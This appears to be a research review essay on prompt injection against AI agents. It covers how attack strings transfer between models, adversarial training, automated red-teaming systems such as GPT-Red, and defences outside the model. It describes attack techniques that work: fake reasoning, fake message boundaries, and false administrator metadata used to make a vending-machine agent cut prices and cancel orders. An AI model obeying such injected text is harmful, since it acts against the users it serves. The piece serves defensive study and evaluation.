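The idea that optimised nonsense strings transfer well between models comes from research on jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimised on a few open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and, much less often, Claude. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent.

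A more recent experiment suggests both were partly right. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search to optimise one suffix on Vicuna-7B, an open model that Zou and colleagues also used. The suffix succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may resemble Vicuna more than an unrelated model would.

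These attacks were all jailbreaks, whose target is easier to achieve than a tool call, so the results probably overstate how well the same kind of text would transfer between agents.

### Noise optimised on one small model

In 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested transfer between agents by running GCG injections optimised on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. The test covered 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from all four AgentDojo settings. They included only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, because an attack that never worked on the original model can't show whether success carries over.

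The share retained is the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on Qwen3-4B. For task-universal text on Qwen3-32B it is:

$$\frac{36.0}{47.5} \approx 0.76$$

| Tested on | Single-task text | Share retained | Task-universal text | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 40% | 36.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 40% | 29.6% | 62% |
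| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 35% | 22.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 3% | 7.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 4% | under 2% each | under 5% |

The injections kept a good part of their effect within the Qwen family but lost almost all of it outside. Model family mattered much more than size. The attacks worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but almost never on GPT-5-mini.

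The rates on Qwen3-4B are far above the 23.0% and 24.1% that the same method achieved over all 80 pairs, because the researchers left out the failures. This is realistic, since an attacker who owns the surrogate would also discard text that doesn't work on it, but it probably makes the fall within the family look steeper than it was. An injection that truly works 10% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six runs, and when it does, its measured rate averages 21%. If the rates on Qwen3-4B come from the same runs that decided which injections to keep, as they appear to, some of them would have dropped even in a second test on Qwen3-4B, though this effect can't explain a fall to under 2%.

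It's harder to say why the attacks failed on GPT-5 and Claude. The noise around the attacker's goal may have had no effect on these models, or their training against injected instructions may have outweighed its effect. GPT-5's tendency to ask for more details may also have stopped some attacks. Testing each target model with the attacker's goal alone would help separate these explanations.

One comparison suggests the noise added little outside the family. Chen and colleagues tested six hand-written attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best succeeded in 23.6% of AgentDojo cases, about three times the rate of the transferred noise. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cases, but an attacker with no access to Gemini would probably have done better with plain English than with text optimised on Qwen3-4B.

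Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to frontier models, but their evidence covers only GCG text from one source model. They did not test other models with the prose injections that TAP found on Qwen3-4B. They also note that searching on several models at once might improve transfer.

### Readable injections and the selection effect

Injections in ordinary language seem to transfer much better, but the published figures are easy to misread. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They assembled their injections instead of searching for them, combining one of seven ways of persuading people, such as appeals to authority or to what others have done, with one of five known ways of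 manipulating models. Pairing the 35 combinations with 18 user tasks gave 630 cases. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to a site the attacker controlled.

They ran all 630 cases on six models and measured how often an injection that worked on one model also worked on another.

| Model | Success rate on all 630 cases | Average transfer of its successful injections to the other five |
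|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 39.1% |

Korgul and colleagues infer that an attacker should develop injections against the most robust agent, because those injections will then work on weaker ones. The order of the table seems to support this, but most of the pattern follows from the way the transfer rate is calculated. If $A$ is the set of injections that work on one model and $B$ the set that work on another, the two transfer rates are:

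$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} \qquad\qquad T_{B \to A} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

GPT-5 clicked in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273, and 71 of these cases were the same. Transfer from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 is therefore 71 out of 80, or 88.8%, and transfer in the other direction is 71 out of 273, or 26.0%. Even if every injection that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, transfer from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80 out of 273, or 29.3%.

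A high transfer rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a demanding test of an attack. Llama 4 Maverick was a weak agent that completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when not under attack. The injections that succeeded against it still had the second-highest transfer rate, because there were few of them.

Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 71 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, about twice the 35 expected if success on the two models were unrelated. Some of this overlap comes from the page layout rather than the wording. Buttons were much more effective than links, and they account for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. If about half the cases used buttons, this alone would raise the expected number from 35 to about 47. The rest of the overlap presumably reflects tasks and wordings that mislead both models.

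So an attacker with an injection that works on GPT-5 can reasonably expect it to work on DeepSeek-R1. But the results don't show that searching for injections on GPT-5 produces better ones, because every model received the same 630 texts.

### Attacks that people found on strong models

A public competition gives better evidence on that question, because participants wrote their attacks against particular models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. In most of them, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew the exact tool call they needed. Success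 rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on all the other models except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

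Attacks found on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, was the easiest target, with 53% of the whole set of attacks working on it. The attacks that people originally found on that model had a success rate of 0% on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training work widely because they have to exploit something more fundamental about how models follow instructions. The selection effect can't explain the whole pattern. On Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the full set of attacks worked 16% of the time, while those from Opus 4.5 worked at least 44%.

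Another explanation is that Opus 4.5 failed mainly in easy scenarios. In the main rounds, participants successfully attacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those 13 scenarios were easy for attackers on every model, any decent attack written for them would seem to transfer well. Comparing attacks developed against different models within the same scenario would settle this.

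Participants could also move freely between models, so someone might have refined an attack on several weaker models before it worked on Opus 4.5. Its later success on those weaker models would then be weak evidence of transfer, because it had been developed on them. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may inflate their figures.

These rates should be compared with how often attacks work again on the model where they first succeeded. When the researchers reran attacks on that model, many failed, though at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. An attack that works on a new model 60% of the time may therefore have lost little or no effectiveness. The total for Opus 4.5 also includes reruns. The full set of attacks worked on it 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times, and at least 22 of those successes were probably from attacks that had first succeeded on Opus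 4.5.

The team published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not transferred to any closed model, and Hofer and colleagues cite them as support for a gap between open and closed models. They are weak evidence because they were selected, so their number doesn't tell us what share of attacks on Qwen fails to transfer. The competition does support the narrower claim that attacks on weak models mostly fail on the strongest ones. But some closed models were among the easiest targets, and 51% of all the attacks in the set succeeded against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

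### Searching on several models at once

If text optimised on one model depends on that model's peculiarities, optimising it on several models should reduce that dependence. Wang and colleagues tested this with ObliInjection by averaging the loss over up to five surrogate models. The surrogates had different tokenisers, so the search could use only tokens that all of them shared. Each row of the table adds one surrogate to those above it. The searches did not use the three target models.

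| Surrogate added | Llama-4-17B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 56.8% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 96.8% | 99.8% | 24.0% |

Optimising the attack text on more surrogate models improved transfer overall, but not with every added model. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B alone succeeded 88.2% of the time on Llama-4-17B, a later model from the same developer, but adding Mistral-7B cut that rate to 20.4%. Text optimised to work on Mistral as well may no longer have exploited features that Llama models share. No text worked on GPT-4o until a fifth surrogate was added, and three in four attempts still failed.

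The researchers' attacks succeeded much more often when the search also queried GPT-4o, the target model, though this was no longer transfer. GPT-4o's interface reported the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which was enough to estimate the loss. If a token of the wanted sentence wasn't among the 20, the researchers assigned it a large fixed loss. With five surrogates and about 120,000 queries to GPT-4o, success on GPT-4o rose to 95.2%.

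But the text optimised with GPT-4o's help also worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the search had never queried. Hofer and colleagues got at most 7.7% on the same model. The two tests differ in almost everything else, and ObliInjection's goal is much easier to achieve than a tool call. I suspect the easier goal explains a large part of the gap, although the wider mix of models probably helped too.

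Which surrogate models an attacker uses may matter as much as how many. *SEAL* (2026) optimised hidden triggers for malicious tools on open Qwen and Llama models. Triggers optimised on Qwen worked well on Llama, but those optimised on Llama worked less well on Qwen, which was generally harder to attack. The paper's hypothesis is that a more resistant surrogate yields triggers that generalise better.

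*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolved jailbreak templates on open models, found a similar pattern. Templates found on smaller or different models did much worse on the largest open target, and the paper recommends using large open models as surrogates. An attack that works on a resistant surrogate has already passed a harder test. But as with TRAP, part of the asymmetry would appear whenever one model is easier to attack, so it doesn't prove that searching on the resistant surrogate produced better text.

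### Why some attacks carry over

One explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar text may develop similar internal features, so an input that activates a feature in one model may activate it in another. If so, even a failed attack should make the output the attacker wants slightly more likely. The altered images that Han and colleagues tested on other vision-language models had this effect in every pairing. Hofer and colleagues counted only completed attacks, so their results don't show whether the noise had this weaker effect on GPT-5. Measuring it would require the target model's output probabilities.

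Another possible explanation for weak transfer is overfitting, where the search settles on text that exploits quirks of the surrogate model. This fits the GCG results well, in which task-universal text, which had to work in many cases, kept 76% of its success on Qwen3-32B, while single-task text kept 40%. It also fits the gains from using more surrogates.

Overfitting to the tokeniser is probably only part of the problem. A different tokeniser could easily break a carefully tuned string, but the text that Wang and colleagues optimised on Llama-3-8B alone worked 52.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and only 8.5% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B. The two Qwen models use essentially the same tokeniser, so something else about them must explain the difference.

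The third explanation is that developers teach models similar habits. Most models learn to follow formatted instructions, complete steps described as required and act on text that looks like a system notice. An attacker can exploit such a habit without knowing a particular model's weights. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a sign of weaknesses in how developers train models to follow instructions.

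Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts, was the most successful strategy in the competition. In the transfer tests, however, it did slightly worse than fake message boundaries or ready-made tool calls, at 27% compared with around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect their reasoning in different formats, which would make an attack that imitates one model's format less effective on another.

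Even a readable instruction can affect some models much more than others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid instructions in 100 research papers and asked models to review them on a ten-point scale. One fixed text demanding praise and no criticism raised the average score by 3.54 points on GPT-OSS-20B, 2.80 on DeepSeek's chat model and 1.91 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 0.20 on GPT-5. OpenAI made both the most and the least affected of these models. All of them could presumably understand the text, so they seem to have differed in how much weight they gave it. However, Zhou and colleagues found that instructions refined against one AI reviewer could also raise scores from another.

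For attacks that look like noise, overfitting seems the best supported of the three explanations, because transfer falls as the target model becomes less similar to the surrogate and improves when attacks are optimised against more models. For readable injections, habits that models share explain more. These habits also explain why prose found on Qwen3-4B may not work on GPT-5, since developers can train a model out of a habit such as obeying anyone who claims authority. Shared representations may contribute to both kinds of transfer, but these experiments barely test this.

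### Le Chat and newer models

Le Chat probably ran the surrogate model or a close relative of it, so the attack's success there doesn't necessarily contradict the results on GPT-5 and Claude. Le Chat is more comparable to the larger Qwen models than to GPT-5. Neither study offers much evidence that optimised noise would work on a product with no open relative.

The Le Chat test was also easier than AgentDojo because the attack text was in the user's own message and a correctly written tool call was enough to count as a success.

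*SEAL* suggests that attacks can sometimes transfer between model families. In one of its two modes, triggers optimised on either open surrogate remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, contrary to the broad claim that attacks optimised on small open models fail on frontier models. The other mode, which relies on contradictions, depended more on how each model reacts to inconsistencies and transferred less broadly. The attacks use malicious tools rather than emails or web pages, and an agent may give more weight to text that explains how to use its tools.

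Attackers can also reuse a trained attack model, rather than a fixed text, against new targets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attack models on progressively harder targets, starting with GPT-5-nano and then two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The training tasks involved GitHub, a code-sharing site, and came from AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with open-ended tasks. The trained attack models also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, including against models they had not faced in training.

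The trained attacker models then succeeded on AgentDojo against the same versions of GPT-5.6 they had trained on, while fixed attacks and the untrained attacker model failed against both. So old attack strings may stop working on a new model even when an attacker model's skill at writing attacks carries over. A developer who tests only known injections would see the old strings fail but miss that a trained attacker can still write new ones that work.

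None of these transfer results involves GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The strongest evidence that frontier models resist noise from open surrogates concerns GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that noise came from a model with 4 billion parameters. Hofer and colleagues leave open whether the gap will last as open models become more capable. An attacker with enough hardware could already search on a much larger open model, and their experiment doesn't show how well the resulting text would transfer.

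## Training models to resist automated attacks

A developer can run the same searches as an attacker, with the advantage of access to the model's weights and as many queries as its computing budget allows. It can then retrain the model on the injections that work, a method called adversarial training. The result depends heavily on which attacks the developer trains on, and any claim about the result is just as sensitive to the choice of test attacks.

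### What the training rewards

The developer collects injections that hijack the current model and places each one in a simulated email, web page or tool output. The agent then attempts the user's task, and training rewards it for good behaviour. Ideally, the developer searches for new attacks on the improved model and repeats the process.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a simple version of the reward:

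$$r = u\,(1 - a)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The agent earns the reward only by doing the user's task and ignoring the injection. Refusing earns nothing, because a user who wants a bill paid still needs the agent to read the bill.

Even with this reward, and with clean tasks mixed into the training, the agents became less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's clean tasks before training and 54.6% to 60.8% afterwards, depending on the attacks used. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to between 25.8% and 29.9%. It fell to about 16% under supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which the model learns to imitate the actions it took when no injection was present. An agent this weak probably resists some attacks only because it can't carry out the injected instructions.

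One problem is that the reward is the same, zero, for an agent that obeys the attacker and an agent that ignores the attacker but stops too early. He and colleagues therefore added a score for each token $y_j$ the agent writes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{P(y_j \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y_j \mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

Because the developer planted the injection, they can point the model to the exact text during training and compute both probabilities for each token. A token gets a positive score if it is more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection. He et al. also trained the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned call serves the user's task.

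They tested this on Qwen3-4B with ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates chat-template markers. The basic reward alone cut the attack's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the full method cut it to 1.4%. The full method's additions to the basic reward improved usefulness more. Under attack, the agent completed 45.5% of user tasks with the basic reward and 58.1% with the full method. It also completed 65.0% of tasks without an attack, slightly more than before training.

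### Adaptive attacks on published defences

A low success rate for a fixed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attacks, and a public competition with over 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

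The table gives the results of the rewriting search against defences for agents.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the user's request in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injections prepared in advance | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect injections | Above 90% |
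| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

Results for Meta-SecAlign vary widely with the attacker. AutoInject, the suffix-writing method described earlier, succeeded in 21.9% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues ran a similar rewriting search against the 8-billion-parameter version, using a small attacker model, and succeeded in 12.5% of cases. That search was a weak test, because it succeeded in only 17.5% of cases against the undefended model. The models and tasks differed between the three studies, but a developer who had seen only the 2% or the 12.5%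 result would have badly overestimated the defence.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers. Training those classifiers on a fixed set of altered images also failed against new attacks. Training helped when it involved searching for fresh attacks on the current model at every stage, but only against the kind of attack searched for.

The study doesn't estimate how often these defences would fail in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately didn't set a tight limit on computing power, and they acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. On a selected subset of cases, the automated rewriting search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated search may still fail against people.

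### GPT-Red

OpenAI has made the search for new attacks part of its training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, in a post (*GPT‑Red*, 2026) and a preprint of the same name (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI ran all the tests of GPT-Red reported in the post and preprint.

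GPT-Red is an attacker model that learns through self-play, in which it and several defender models train against each other. Each round starts with an ordinary training task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The software selects something an outsider could plausibly change, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red an attacker's goal. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, but it can't alter privileged files or the user's instructions.

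GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. After each test, it may see everything the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. Automatic checks reject final attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something outside the permitted area. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attacker's goal succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Training then updates both models.

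Training both the attacker and the defender gives the attacker increasingly difficult targets. In a smaller trial run, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current technique, then recovered as the attacker found another. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different strengths. In an early experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

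GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because of its capabilities.

The company tested GPT-Red on a copy of the public injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training. It found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants. Some of this advantage came from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it could not test drafts and did much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

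OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, though few outside attackers would have such an accurate copy to practise on.

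In another test, GPT-Red tried to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Codex used GPT-5.4 mini. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, and had trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. One attack from an early version of GPT-Red used text that imitated a model's own reasoning, and could fool GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The rate is below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

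OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Its failure rate is about 75 times as high for indirect injections, the kind an agent faces when it reads a stranger's email. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August update of OpenAI's system card (its published safety report on the model) gives average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra version and 2.94% against Luna.

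Wallace and colleagues also set harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They held back some collections of tasks and all of agentic coding as well. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the test. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

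A test by Anthropic, a competitor, shows much less progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% on GPT-5.5. The card also rates the other versions of GPT-5.6 as less robust than Sol, the opposite of the order in OpenAI's indirect tests.

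These results are consistent with OpenAI's. A rate of 3.77% per attempt could easily produce more than 20% over 15 attempts, and OpenAI's differences between the three versions are small. But the lack of improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 suggests that some of the gain is specific to GPT-Red's style of attack, which would fit the experience with image classifiers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, as OpenAI does in its own, but *Climbing the Hill* also found that newly trained attackers could beat Luna and Terra.

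### More attacks or more kinds of attack

A large collection of successful attacks can still teach the model little if they exploit only a few of its weaknesses. Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses. Training on 7,000 injections that exploit three of them may leave the other seven unfixed, whereas training on 4,000 that exploit six would leave only four.

He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They trained one copy of a model on injections found by RL-Hammer and another on injections found by PISmith, the trained attackers compared earlier. Both attackers had found their injections on AgentDyn tasks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer had found 4,282 injections and PISmith 7,132. The researchers then used ChatInject, TAP and a rewriting search to attack the copies on 40 AgentDojo cases.

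The table gives the success rate of whichever of the three attacks did best. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
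| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. He et al. suggest that both attackers kept rewording a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished.

OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. Its paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a method for generating more varied attacks, including indirect injections.

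PIPETTE rewards new techniques directly. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the system condenses these descriptions into 32 basic techniques. Another model then grades how fully the known techniques explain a new attack, on a scale that converts to a score $E$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward is:

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a new technique earns no reward unless it works. The system rebuilds its list every 25 training steps, so repeating a technique that was new last time no longer earns this reward.

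There is some evidence that variety matters more than number, but it is weak. The rates of 27.5% and 47.5% represent 11 and 19 hijacked cases out of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In the other three rows, RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two cases. The researchers picked the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages overstate how often an agent would fail on AgentDojo as a whole.

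A difference in capability may also explain a little of the gap. The copy of Qwen3-4B trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of clean tasks, compared with 54.6% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, and a more capable agent can carry out more of an attacker's instructions.

PIPETTE's success could come from the variety of its injections or from their number, because its collection was also the largest, at 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B. A better test would train copies of the model on equal-sized samples from each collection. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause, and they have not checked the grader's scores against human judgement.

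The complete PIPETTE system, with its added checks and token scores, reduced the success rate of rewriting searches of up to 248 attempts per case from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. But the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE's design. MELON did much worse against an attacker with knowledge of its design, and PIPETTE has not yet faced a comparable test.

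### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for direct injections, this gives:

$$1 - 0.9995^{1{,}000} \approx 39\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9995^{10{,}000} \approx 99\%$$

At the 3.77% reported for indirect injections, an attacker would have an even chance after about 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100.

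Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. OpenAI's 0.05% attack success rate is an average over many environments, so it could come from one environment in 2,000 where attacks always succeed. In that case, 10,000 attempts in any other environment would all fail.

Published results for Claude models show this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares the measured rates with the rates that independent attempts would produce.

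| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

In these tests, the independence formula overestimates the failure rate every time, and by a wide margin after 100 or more attempts. After 100 attempts, 37% of the cases for Opus 4.5 had still not failed, whereas the formula predicts fewer than 1%.

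It can also be too optimistic. An attacker who studies each failure, as GPT-Red does when it tests drafts, may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. One success also makes later attacks more likely to succeed, because the attacker can send the text that worked to other people who use the same agent. Ten thousand failed attempts on the attacker's own account might be worthwhile if they produce one reusable injection, unless the vendor notices them.

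### Which attacker the developers assume

Developers' figures are hard to compare because they are based on attackers with different abilities. OpenAI's direct-injection figure for GPT-5.6 is based on attacks by GPT-Red, which is a strong attacker but also helped train the model. In the indirect-injection exercise that Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-Red could test draft attacks on the target, and the success rate was below 4%. They tested the model without the protections that surround it in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would presumably succeed less often.

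Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are based on up to 15 attempts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the benchmark contains 1,130 broadly applicable attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. If the test draws from that collection, its attacker can try many proven attacks but doesn't adapt them to Opus 5. The 2.0% success rate would then be weak evidence of how well Opus 5 resists an attacker who trains against it.

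For earlier models, Anthropic assumed a more persistent attacker. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.5 system card describes campaigns of up to 200 attempts by attackers that used reinforcement learning. On Opus 4.6, attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A single success rate for a model therefore leaves out large differences between the products built on it.

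The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). The same article notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

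None of these figures covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, but resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to prompt injections.

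## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training lowers the chance that an injection hijacks an agent, but a developer can also accept that some injections will work and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Mistral did this on a small scale when it blocked external images in Le Chat, though the change did not make the model more resistant to injections.

The fix covered only image fetches. An agent with a browsing or email tool could still use it to send data out, and a chat agent could still show an ordinary link that leaks data when the user clicks it. Some attacks don't need to send data out. Fu and colleagues mention booking hotels the user didn't ask for and deleting the user's data.

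### The argument and its premises

The argument for defences outside the model is that some injections will succeed, but an injection does harm only if the runtime executes a call, and the runtime can refuse a call whatever the model has written. If these premises hold, developers can protect users by restricting calls, without making the model resist every attack.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) supports the first premise by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. The database then could not read the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that separates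 commands from data, so a model can't provide the same guarantee.

However, a developer may not need a guarantee. If training makes successful attacks rare enough, the developer could lose less from an occasional attack than from heavily restricting the agent. This is more plausible for an agent that drafts replies than for one that moves money, because an attacker can keep trying to steal the money and a single success may be expensive.

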